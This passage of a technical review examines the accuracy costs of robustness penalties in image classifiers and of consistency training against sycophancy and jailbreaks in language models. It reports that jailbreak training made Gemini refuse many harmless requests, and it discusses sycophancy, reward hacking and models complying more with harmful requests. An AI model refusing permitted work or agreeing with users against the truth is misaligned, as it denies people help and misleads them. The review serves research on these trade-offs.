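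Rajput argues for using an isotropic penalty by default because it covers every direction and needs no estimate of the nuisance. With Σ′ = I, the solution is v/(1 + 2λ), and the average squared response to any deployment change falls by a factor of (1 + 2λ)². Every penalty that covers all the relevant directions reduces this response in proportion to 1/λ² once λ is large, so matching the penalty to those directions improves only the constant factor.

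However, the theorem counts only the reduction in sensitivity, not the task loss paid for it. In the same model, the isotropic penalty raises the task loss by

½‖v‖² · (2λ/(1 + 2λ))².

At λ = 0.5, the penalty removes 75% of the squared response and adds a quarter of the loss that deleting the predictor would add. As λ goes to infinity, the penalty does delete the predictor, leaving a constant output with no sensitivity at all. In the running example, this limit adds 1.09 to the squared error, whereas a matched penalty adds at most 0.09. Rajput acknowledges that too large a weight can lower clean accuracy, and recommends keeping the penalty small relative to the task loss.

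The constant factor can also matter a lot at the weights people use in practice. If a penalty of fixed total weight is spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a small image, any 16 directions receive only 2% of that weight.

In a chest X-ray experiment in the same paper, the default isotropic penalty lowered clean accuracy to 89.1%, from 90.7% with ordinary training and 90.2% with noise but no penalty. Accuracy under the most damaging of the tested image changes rose from 62.5% with ordinary training to 66.9% with noise and 69.2% with the penalty. Virtual adversarial training did better on both measures, with 92.6% and 81.7%. The 5.4-point gain in Rajput's other chest X-ray study came against a reference model nearly five points less accurate than the one in this experiment. Both studies trained each version once.

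### Matched penalties in trained networks

Rajput tested the principle on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, by adding strong noise to the test images in 16 chosen directions. The networks had trained on 2,000 images. In the main test, Rajput completely blocked the network's response to the selected directions, which imitates an infinitely heavy penalty. The table gives accuracy on the noisy images, averaged over five runs, so it measures the benefit of each choice but not the accuracy lost on clean images.

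| Method | No penalty | Isotropic | Matched | Wrong directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking, directions known in advance | 39.9% | 65.5% | 75.8% | 44.1% |
| Blocking, directions estimated from samples | 45.6% | 67.7% | 76.2% | 44.4% |
| Trainable penalty, directions known in advance | 44.0% | 61.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% |

With blocking, the order matches the theorem's prediction, and it stays the same when Rajput estimates the directions from samples of the noise. The directions were easy to estimate because the noise actually lay in 16 directions.

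With the trainable penalty, which a designer would normally use, the three choices differ by only three points, while the standard deviation between runs is 2.6 to 5.6 points. Even penalising the wrong directions raised the score by almost 18 points, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than the choice of direction. Raising λ from 2 to 128 produced no clear difference between the matched penalty and the wrong one.

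Directions can also be impossible to estimate. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from different sources, the estimated nuisance had no dominant directions. In such a case, the sixteenth or twentieth strongest direction is barely stronger than the next, so any cutoff is arbitrary. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 64.5% with the estimated directions removed and 67.2% with none removed. Rajput advises checking for a clear drop in strength from one direction to the next before trusting a matched penalty.

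The most favourable case for matching comes from a task where the nuisance is easy to name. CodeBERT, a language model trained on program code, had to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Renaming variables doesn't change what code does, so Rajput penalised sensitivity to the names. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

| Penalty | Original code | Renamed variables |
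| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| On variable names | 93.1% | 87.3% |
| On the informative parts instead | 93.3% | 68.8% |

The matched penalty gained ten points on renamed code and lost 0.1 points of clean accuracy. The wrong penalty lost 8.5 points on renamed code, but its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Clean accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a penalty points in the wrong direction. These are single runs, but the differences on renamed code are large.

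Comparing a model only before and after training with a penalty can make the penalty seem responsible for gains that ordinary training would also produce. In one experiment, further training without a penalty cut the word error rate of Whisper, a speech recogniser, from 23.3% to 13.9%. Training with the matched penalty cut it to 14.6%, and training with a penalty on the wrong directions cut it to 14.0%.

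On CIFAR-10, Rajput compared penalties on a small vision transformer, with three runs per penalty. Here the matched penalty covered the directions in which an adversarial attack typically moved the images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under Gaussian noise | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task loss only | 78.0% | 50.2% | 22.2% |
| Isotropic penalty | 78.4% | 73.6% | 20.3% |
| Matched penalty | 81.0% | 73.8% | 16.6% |
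| Adversarial training | 64.7% | 62.2% | 44.6% |

The matched penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points, while adversarial training lowered it by 13.3. But the matched penalty gave no protection against the attack whose directions it penalised. One likely reason is that it reduces the average response over those directions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change to each image. Adversarial training took about 21 minutes, compared with 6 for the matched penalty and 3 for ordinary training.

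### When the penalised input determines the answer

QM9 is a dataset of small molecules with properties computed from the positions of their atoms. Moving an atom changes the molecule's energy, so a model that ignores positions must lose accuracy. In Rajput's first study of this dataset, a model trained with noise on atom features had a mean absolute error of 23.7 without a consistency penalty on those features and 22.0 with one. When the noise moved the atoms instead, the error was 61.9 without the penalty and 45.3 with it.

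Position noise with unchanged labels raised the error here, and the consistency penalty reversed part of the increase. If we count the noise as a smoothness penalty too, smoothing over positions nearly doubled the error in total, from 23.7 to 45.3.

The later paper on the Matching Principle found a far smaller effect with a different network:

| Position noise in training | Error on clean molecules | Error with atoms displaced by 0.20 Å |
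| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.1 | 52.1 |
| 0.01 Å | 24.9 | 47.4 |
| 0.15 Å | 25.7 | 41.5 |

A displacement of 0.15 Å is roughly a tenth of a typical bond length. Smoothing at that scale raised the clean error by only 2%, so the near-doubling in the first study cannot be a general effect of smoothing over positions. Some of it probably came from how that network was trained. Smoothing still raised the error in both studies, because a penalty strong enough to make a network ignore a large displacement must also make it ignore differences between real molecules in the data.

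### How strong should the penalty be?

Nobody knows in advance which penalty weights are weak for a given network, so Rajput rescales the weight during training to keep the penalty from exceeding a fixed fraction of the task loss. This fraction is called the cap. With a cap of 0.30, the penalty is at most 23% of the sum of the penalty and the task loss.

With six caps from 0.10 to 0.60, the small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 80.1% to 81.3% on clean images and from 57.8% to 60.9% under the heaviest noise. Neither measure rose or fell steadily with the cap, and single runs vary by about three points anyway. Without the penalty, the same network trained on noisy copies reached about 80% clean accuracy. This suggests that the penalty had little effect at any of these strengths, so the sweep doesn't show that a heavy penalty is safe.

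A cap on the penalty's share of the loss doesn't limit the accuracy cost, either. In the running example with ρ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the matched penalty λb² at the trained solution peaks at 0.0225, when λ = 1. It falls at larger λ because b² shrinks faster than λ grows. The task loss is at least 0.25, so even a cap of 0.10 never takes effect, and λ can rise until the model ignores the nuisance completely and the squared error is 36% higher.

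The amount of noise mattered much more than the cap. Rajput trained the transformer at several noise levels, given here as standard deviations, and tested each version at several levels:

| Training noise | Clean accuracy | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.10 | Test noise 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| 0.10 | 80.9% | 78.9% | 75.7% | 54.5% |
| 0.15 | 80.2% | 78.2% | 73.7% | 64.6% |
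| 0.20 | 81.3% | 78.0% | 74.6% | 69.1% |

Training with too much noise reduced accuracy far less than training with too little. At a test noise of 0.05, the network trained at 0.20 was 1.4 points less accurate than the one trained at 0.05. At a test noise of 0.20, training with too little noise lowered accuracy by 23 points. Rajput's rule is to use the largest training noise that leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

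The rule assumes that the designer can detect a change in clean accuracy. When single runs vary by three points, a real loss of one or two points would go unnoticed, so the designer needs repeated runs and a large held-out set. The rule also assumes that overall clean accuracy reflects every loss that matters. But a penalty can remove most correct answers for a rare class while changing overall accuracy by only two or three points, as in the imbalanced Gaussian example. Finally, the rule assumes that the noise doesn't change the correct label.

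This sweep didn't find the limit needed to apply the rule, because clean accuracy was still 81.3% at the highest noise tested. On QM9, only 0.01 Å of the two noise levels in the table leaves the clean error no higher than before. Following the rule there gives up more than half of the improvement on displaced atoms, so someone who expects large displacements might reasonably accept the 2% rise in clean error at the other level.

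### Smaller radii near the decision boundary

Adversarial training normally uses the same attack radius for every image. If a correctly classified image is close to the decision boundary, a full-size attack pushes it well into another class's region. Fitting such examples bends the boundary, which can cause errors on other clean images.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much these examples contribute to robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and identified the correctly classified images whose predicted class could be changed by an attack a tenth of that size. Shrinking the attack on these boundary images to a tenth during training, or removing it, made almost no difference to robust accuracy, and a suitably reduced attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images in the same way badly damaged robustness.

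Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned but Boundary Says Sorry*, had already argued that adversarial training puts too much pressure on the most difficult examples. They measure how well the network has learned an example by how consistently it responds to the image and its attacked version. By this measure, the network has best learned the examples on which attacks still succeed after training. They argue that more pressure on these examples distorts the boundary without improving robustness. The experiment with reduced radii fits this account, although it doesn't test how the boundary's shape changes.

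The full method of Wang and colleagues, RAAT, combines the smaller radius with a consistency penalty. RAAT attacks two augmented versions of an image and blends the results. The penalty measures how far the prediction for this blend is from the same blend of the predictions for the two unattacked versions. For very small attacks, a function that changes at a constant rate between the two versions incurs no penalty. The term therefore penalises curvature but not a steady slope, which a Jacobian penalty does penalise. The table gives averages over three runs with a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

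| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial training with an earlier consistency penalty | 83.4% | 47.7% | 58.5% | 25.4% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 58.5% | 25.7% |

RAAT improves on plain adversarial training in all four columns, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. The earlier consistency penalty, which uses the full radius throughout, achieves most of that gain. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, RAAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.5%, the same as with plain adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reaches about 95%, so RAAT recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy. It also attacks two versions of each image, which makes an already slow procedure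 slower. Wang and colleagues list computational efficiency as an open concern for adversarial training.

Varying the radius more freely can sacrifice a lot of robustness for a small gain in clean accuracy. An earlier method, MMA, adapts each image's radius to its distance from the decision boundary. In a comparison compiled by Wang and colleagues for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MMA had 85.5% clean accuracy and 37.2% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with averaged weights had 83.5% and 49.9%. MMA's clean accuracy was therefore 2 points higher, but its robust accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

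Other researchers have done the opposite and given boundary images more weight. Two such methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, scored below 80% clean accuracy and below 40% robust accuracy in the same comparison. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, however, MAIL had the second-best average of clean and robust accuracy among ten methods, after RAAT. Most of these figures come from the methods' original papers, which used different training recipes, so they don't establish which treatment of boundary images is better.

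### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A designer can also leave one network entirely unpenalised and combine it with a robust one. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities of the two:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · standard + α · robust.

This works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the robust network has weight α = 0.6 in the mixture. On a clean image, it might give 50% to a wrong class and 40% to the correct one. If the standard network gives the correct class 99%, the mixture gives it 64% and classifies the image correctly. Under attack, the standard network might give 100% to a wrong class. If the robust network still gives 90% to the correct class and 10% to the wrong one, the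 mixture gives them 54% and 46%.

If 80% of the mixture came from the standard network and 20% from the robust one, the attack would succeed. In general, the mixture keeps the robust network's answer everywhere within a given radius if that network's lead over every other class stays at or above (1 − α)/α, where α is the robust network's weight. This threshold is 0.67 when α = 0.6. A lead in probability cannot exceed 1, so any guarantee that makes no assumptions about the standard network needs α to be at least ½. Averaging logits instead of probabilities would not give this protection, because an attacked network's logits have no upper limit.

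The guaranteed radius shrinks as the standard network gets more weight. Suppose the robust network's probabilities have a known limit on their slope and its lead on a clean image is 0.9. By Bai and colleagues' formula, the mixture's guaranteed radius at α = 0.6 is only 26% of the robust network's alone. But α can be changed after training, whereas changing the penalty weight means training a new network.

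A fixed α is a compromise, because the standard network works better on clean images and the robust network works better on most attacked ones. Bai and colleagues therefore adapt a detector of adversarial images into a third network that chooses α for each input. On CIFAR-100 the system reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255. When it was submitted to RobustBench, it was the second most robust entry, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher than any other listed model's.

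That is still about eleven points below the best ordinary CIFAR-100 model in Bunzel's comparison, but the average robust model in that comparison loses 29.5 points. Part of the gain may come from pretraining on large datasets, which the standard network can use more easily than a robust one can. Every prediction requires running three networks. Only the mixture's decisions are robust, and its probabilities can still jump when an attack fools the standard network, so it would not suit a use that needs them to change smoothly.

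The network that chooses α is a new target, because an attacker who lowers α makes the system rely more on the standard network. Bai and colleagues added a term to AutoAttack that lowers α, and trained the choosing network against this modified attack. They found that it resists the kinds of attack it was trained on, but how well it would resist a new kind is unknown. A designer can keep a formal guarantee by setting a minimum for α that is greater than ½, but the system then relies less on the standard network for clean images, where that network is the more accurate of the two.

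## What does it cost to make language models ignore irrelevant context?

Text has no natural counterpart to a small change in a pixel, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word can preserve it. A designer who wants a language model to ignore something therefore has to supply pairs of prompts, one plain and one *wrapped* with the irrelevant material. That material may be the user's opinion about the answer, facts that nudge the model into adopting a persona, or a different template around the same question. A paraphrase instead changes the wording itself. Consistency training on such pairs is a matched penalty whose directions the designer specifies by example.

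Most of this work targets *sycophancy* and *jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's view even when the view is wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing.

### When wording should change the answer

In *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) define a meaning-preserving change as one that leaves the probabilities of a prompt's possible interpretations almost the same. Nobody can observe those probabilities, so the designer has to judge which changes qualify.

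The judgement that context is irrelevant can be wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a pair of prompts as an example. The plain prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user will accept significant risk for higher returns. They treat the addition as a cue for bad advice, but a good adviser would also take it into account. A model that gives both users the same answer ignores relevant information.

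Even a user's guess can be informative. Suppose a model working alone answers 70% of some questions correctly, and the users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time. A model that ignores their suggestions then scores 10 percentage points lower than one that adopts them. If the users are right only 30% of the time, adopting their suggestions lowers accuracy by 40 points. In the running example, the first group of users corresponds to a nuisance with a large ρ. Tests of sycophancy usually include only wrong suggestions, so they can't detect the accuracy lost by ignoring a user who is right.

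### The model's own answer as the target

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore a user's suggested answer. They first collected the model's responses to plain multiple-choice questions, often with step-by-step reasoning. They then added a suggested answer to each question and fine-tuned the model to give its original response. The suggestions were random and sometimes right, so the model could not succeed by rejecting all of them.

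This method needs no correct labels, because the target is the model's earlier answer. It therefore also reinforces the model's mistakes on plain prompts.

Chua and colleagues measured the bias by counting how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. They also trained a control model on its own responses to plain prompts, to separate the effect of training for consistency from that of further fine-tuning.

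| | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias towards a suggested answer | 23 points | 16 points | 3 points |
| Average of eight biases not used in training | 43 points | 38 points | 27 points |
| Accuracy on plain prompts | 62.9% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 48.0% | 50.2% | 59.0% |

After consistency training, the model is 1.4 points less accurate than the original model but 0.4 points more accurate than the control. The small loss therefore seems to come from further fine-tuning rather than from consistency. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions paired with the model's own responses, which helped preserve its ability to follow instructions.

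The eight untrained biases included misleading examples and irrelevant facts. Training hardly changed the model's sensitivity to the order of two answers, which went from 51 points to 49. There is no obvious way to train against this bias directly, because one of the two answers must always come first in the prompt.

### Matching internal activity

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare this method with one that acts inside the model. Their activation consistency training minimises the average, over layers and token positions, of

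‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the activity in the model's main internal pathway, the residual stream. The target h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed, so the model can't lower the penalty just by shrinking all its activity. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because matching more positions made training unstable.

Before training anything, they tested the idea on the small model Gemma 2 2B by copying its activity on the plain prompt into its processing of the wrapped one. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied the activity at a single layer, the rate was only 65%, which suggests that the user's opinion affects the answer through many layers.

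The next table gives the results of training five Google models. Resistance is the share of questions on which the model avoids the wrong answer the user suggests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, run here without user suggestions.

| Model | Resistance, untrained | Resistance, outputs matched | Resistance, activity matched | MMLU, untrained | MMLU, outputs matched | MMLU, activity matched |
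| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Matching outputs raises resistance by 10 to 13 points in the Gemma models and slightly raises their MMLU scores. Gemini, the strongest model, gains only 3.2 points of resistance and loses 1.2 points on MMLU. Matching Gemini's internal activity instead raises resistance by only 0.7 points and lowers its MMLU score by 2.5 points. These are the best runs from a search over learning rates, chosen by a score that rewards both resistance and accuracy, so a poorly chosen learning rate could lower accuracy further.

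The two methods change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs made the answers more consistent but made the internal activity on the two prompts less similar. Training on internal activity barely reduced the loss used for matching outputs.

### Fresh and stale targets

A developer could save effort by training on good responses that another model wrote earlier. Irpan and colleagues call these targets stale, because they may reflect an outdated policy or a weaker model. The model being trained writes fresh targets itself, so imitating them should change little except how it responds to the wrapper.

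The difference between training on stale and fresh responses was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on stale responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only to 89.1% after training on fresh ones. The stale responses also reduced its resistance to wrong suggestions, to 81.4%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 68% on MMLU questions in experiments by Chua and colleagues, so Gemini may have learned to imitate the weaker model.

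That can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2 2B started below GPT-3.5-Turbo's level, yet stale targets lowered its score from 61.0% to 52.8%. Gemma 3 27B started well above that level and lost only 1.7 points. A mismatch in style or format may matter as much as the quality of the answers. Fresh targets avoid both problems.

In the jailbreak experiments, the stale targets came from the previous generation of each model and did much less damage. Fresh targets still gave higher MMLU scores in all three comparisons, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

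### Other parts of the transformer

These language models are transformers, whose layers each have two main parts. Attention determines how much each position in the text draws on the others, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces one penalty on differences in attention and another on differences in feed-forward activity.

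Across five models, the attention penalty left an average of about 2% of the original bias towards suggested answers on new questions, and the feed-forward penalty left 19%. Both penalties reduced the bias more than matching outputs did. This near-complete success was limited to prompts similar to those in training. On a different test of sycophancy, Gemma 3 4B still agreed with users 79% of the time after training with the attention penalty, compared with 90% before.

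The loss of general ability appears small, but the reporting is confusing. The main text gives changes of at most 0.02% on MMLU and a conversation benchmark, while the appendix it cites covers three other benchmarks and shows drops of up to 1.3 points. In the appendix, all sixteen trained versions of the two Gemma models match the untrained average to three decimal places, which is hard to explain if training changed any answers. A separate, more informative set of MMLU results covers three small models, in which the best penalties on internal activity changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.6 points.

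Gautam and colleagues also tried consistency training on new faults. In one, a prompt lists harmless facts about a historical or fictional figure, and the model begins to answer as that person. They trained Gemma 3 27B on one persona and tested it on 44. Matching outputs stopped the model from adopting any of them and left its behaviour under benign personas intact. The feed-forward penalty also stopped the model from adopting personas, but worsened its answers under benign ones.

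### Templates and paraphrases

A prompt template is the fixed wording around a question, such as "Is this review positive?" or "Classify the sentiment". It should carry almost no information about the answer, so in theory a model should lose almost no accuracy by ignoring it. In practice, the choice of template can change a model's score greatly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), cites measurements by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat's score differed by 45 points between the best and worst wordings.

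Choosing a better template doesn't solve this problem, because a template that helps with one question can hurt with another. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on average.

The usual remedy is to train on several templates at once, but their gradients often push the same parameter in opposite directions. Sadrieh found such conflicts in 57% of the trainable parameters. Suppose three templates give gradients of 3, 2 and −2 for one parameter. Their average is only 1, because the third cancels the second. Sadrieh's methods first remove some of the gradient entries, then average only those that share the majority sign. If none of the three is removed, the result here is 2.5.

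In fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variance between templates on individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy. Training on a mixture of templates without resolving the conflicts gave the highest accuracy. A consistency penalty on the output probabilities made the model more consistent on data like the training data, but not on new tasks.

Training a model to ignore one kind of irrelevant context doesn't automatically teach it to ignore another. Chua and colleagues used consistency training to teach a model to ignore users' suggestions, but this did not help it ignore the wording of questions. Across ten paraphrases of each question, the spread of the answers, measured as entropy, was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 bits for both the control and the model with consistency training.

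Rajput measured paraphrase sensitivity in BERT, a small language model he had fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With a consistency penalty on the representation, replacing words with synonyms moved a sentence's representation by 1.01 instead of 4.38, a reduction of 77%. Accuracy fell by 0.69 percentage points. Rajput describes this as approximately a case of screening, for which the theory predicts a small loss of accuracy.

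The 77% probably overstates the benefit. In a separate comparison, the penalty reduced movement under paraphrase by 91%, from 0.0375 to 0.0033. But the ratio of that movement to movement under similar edits that were not paraphrases fell only from 0.68 to 0.63, which implies that movement under the other edits also fell by about 90%. Most of the reduction was therefore not specific to paraphrases.

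Rajput also reports the distance between sentences of the same class divided by the distance between classes, a ratio that overall shrinkage doesn't affect. Under paraphrase it fell by 26%, so the penalty did more than shrink the representation. None of these measures counts how often a paraphrase changed the classifier's answer, which is what a user would notice.

### Refusing harmless requests

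A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, just as a classifier can resist every attack by always giving the same answer. This might not show up on MMLU, because its questions rarely look dangerous. Irpan and colleagues therefore also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two jailbreak test sets and two sets of these harmless requests.

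| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Internal activity matched | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs matched, stale targets | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| Outputs matched, fresh targets | 5.7% | 75.5% |

Matching outputs with fresh targets nearly eliminates successful jailbreaks but makes the model refuse about 18 more of every hundred harmless requests. On one of the two harmless sets, it answers 73.1% of requests, down from 98.1%. Stale targets do better on harmless requests here, so fresh targets don't protect every kind of ability.

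The choice of training examples probably explains much of this loss of helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, so every training target was a refusal. They left out the harmless requests with helpful answers that developers normally add, in order to compare the methods in isolation. They also chose the final model by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

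The two sets of harmless requests are also small, with 86 and 105 requests, and unusually difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the table suggests. On Gemma 3 27B, matching outputs cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 76.4% to 11.0%. The share of harmless requests the model answered stayed at 93.0% in one set and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% in the other.

General ability may also have declined. After jailbreak training with fresh targets, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU. Irpan and colleagues compare this only with the 84.9% it scored after training with stale targets, but the untrained model scored 90.3% in their sycophancy experiments. If the two tests were run the same way, jailbreak training lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, four times the drop from training the same model against sycophancy.

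### Ignoring context that matters

Training a model to disregard a user's opinion may also teach it to disregard instructions. Chua and colleagues tested for this with tasks in which the user wants something that looks like a mistake, such as an exact copy of a text that contains small errors. A model that has learned to ignore misleading text may correct the errors instead of copying them.

Average accuracy on these tasks was 52.4% for the original model, 49.5% for the control and 45.0% after consistency training. Further fine-tuning accounts for 2.9 points of the loss, and consistency training for another 4.5. The same model scored 8.4 out of 10 on a general test of instruction-following both before and after training. Performance fell only on tasks that depend on the unusual part of the prompt.

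Gautam and colleagues found a more serious conflict between two kinds of consistency. After repeated rejection by a user, Gemma 3 27B produces responses that resemble distress. Training it to respond as it would without the rejections lowered its average frustration score from 4.5 to 0.5 on a ten-point scale, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

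### Making a fault more consistent

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on plain prompts. Africa and Mani tested what happens when it doesn't by giving open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults. They applied seven consistency methods to the resulting 108 faulty models. Five of the methods generate new training responses from the model, for example by choosing its most confident response. The other two match outputs or internal activity between plain and wrapped prompts.

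The table shows how much those two methods changed the fault's rate, in percentage points, with each figure averaged over 20 runs. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that arises from training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

| Fault | Outputs matched | Internal activity matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
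| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading correlations | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Both methods greatly reduced the first two faults. Matching internal activity increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. Matching outputs increased it in 13 of 20, which could easily happen by chance. Across all the methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the runs.

Africa and Mani argue that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from prompt to prompt and reinforces stable ones. Their sycophantic models praised and agreed with the user in a rigid pattern, while reward hacking took many forms. This argument would also explain why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, who started from models that usually answered plain prompts well. Africa and Mani say their sycophantic models often showed the fault even on plain prompts, so the training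 targets contained it. However, the plain prompt in their printed example is an arithmetic question with no user opinion to agree with, so it isn't clear how its answer could be sycophantic.

The evidence for the mechanism is also mixed. If a method picks the highest-scoring of several responses, it should increase a fault only when faulty responses tend to score higher. Africa and Mani found little relation between score and fault in most cases. Yet sycophancy barely changed when they trained models on one unselected response per prompt, but increased under several of the selection and revision methods. They conclude that training on self-generated text explains most of the reductions in other faults, while scoring and selection increase sycophancy.

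Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but fell by 0.2 in versions already trained to follow instructions and human preferences, as most deployed assistants are. The faults are artificial, language models judged many of the responses, and the largest models had only one run per condition. The study therefore shows that entrenchment can happen, but not how often it would in a deployed assistant.

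As a side effect, the model complied more with harmful requests, regardless of the type of fault. On a standard set of these requests, scored from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (full compliance), the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

### Learning a task while preserving other behaviour

In the work on sycophancy and jailbreaks, training only had to teach the models consistency. The trade-off is harder when training must also teach a task that encourages the fault. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compare seven methods for preventing the fault using only a small set of examples of good behaviour. With every method, better behaviour outside the task came with some loss of performance on it.

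In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which users always proposed correct answers. Its arithmetic improved, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about medicine and capital cities. Africa and Mani created their sycophantic models the same way.

Adding examples of good behaviour to the training data did not prevent the fault unless they were given so much weight that performance on the task fell. The most effective method penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's outputs and the original model's on those examples. It did better than more elaborate methods, including a penalty on changes in internal activity. It resembles consistency training, except that consistency training compares one model's outputs on two prompts.

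These results don't show how much ability a model generally loses when it is made to behave better. In the other experiment, the task was to give harmful medical advice without becoming harmful on other topics, so "performance" meant succeeding at something undesirable. The arithmetic results varied widely between runs, and both experiments used small models.

The protection these methods gave also depended on the choice of examples. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, and examples from more distant subjects failed. A designer therefore has to anticipate where the fault will appear, just as a matched penalty has to cover every direction in which the inputs will change.

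## How are accuracy costs reported, and what do the reports leave out?

Papers on smoothness penalties usually give one or two numbers for clean accuracy. Those on robust image classifiers typically report the new network's clean and robust accuracy, but no figures for an ordinary network. In Bunzel's example, someone deciding whether to deploy a network with 84% clean accuracy can compare it with other robust networks, but cannot tell whether robustness lowered its accuracy by two points or by ten. An incorrect figure for the ordinary network is no better than a missing one. Bunzel's own comparison once included a wrong figure for the ordinary ResNet-18, which made one robust network look 21 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

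Many papers report results for only one penalty weight, which shows that one combination of accuracy and robustness is achievable but not whether a nearby weight would have been better. If Zhang and colleagues had reported TRADES only at a weight of 5, readers would not know that a weight of 2 raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers robust accuracy by 2.4 points.

Papers also commonly report a loss of "less than one point". Rajput's sentiment classifier, for example, lost 0.69 points. The usual validation set for that task has 872 sentences, so if Rajput used it, the classifier got six fewer sentences right.

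For language models, the evidence about accuracy costs often comes from a handful of general benchmarks. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, describe this practice in work on compression, which makes a model smaller or cheaper to run, for example by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Papers on consistency training use MMLU in much the same way. A stable MMLU score shows that the model can still pick the right letter in a multiple-choice exam. It gives little evidence about the quality of longer answers or about which requests the model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, began to reject harmless requests after it was trained to resist jailbreaks.

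The scoring rule can affect the reported accuracy loss more than the change in the model does. *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, a 2026 study of updates to commercial language models, reports that one update lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under loose scoring. A penalty that changes only how a model formats its answers could therefore appear to reduce accuracy under strict scoring but have almost no effect under loose scoring.

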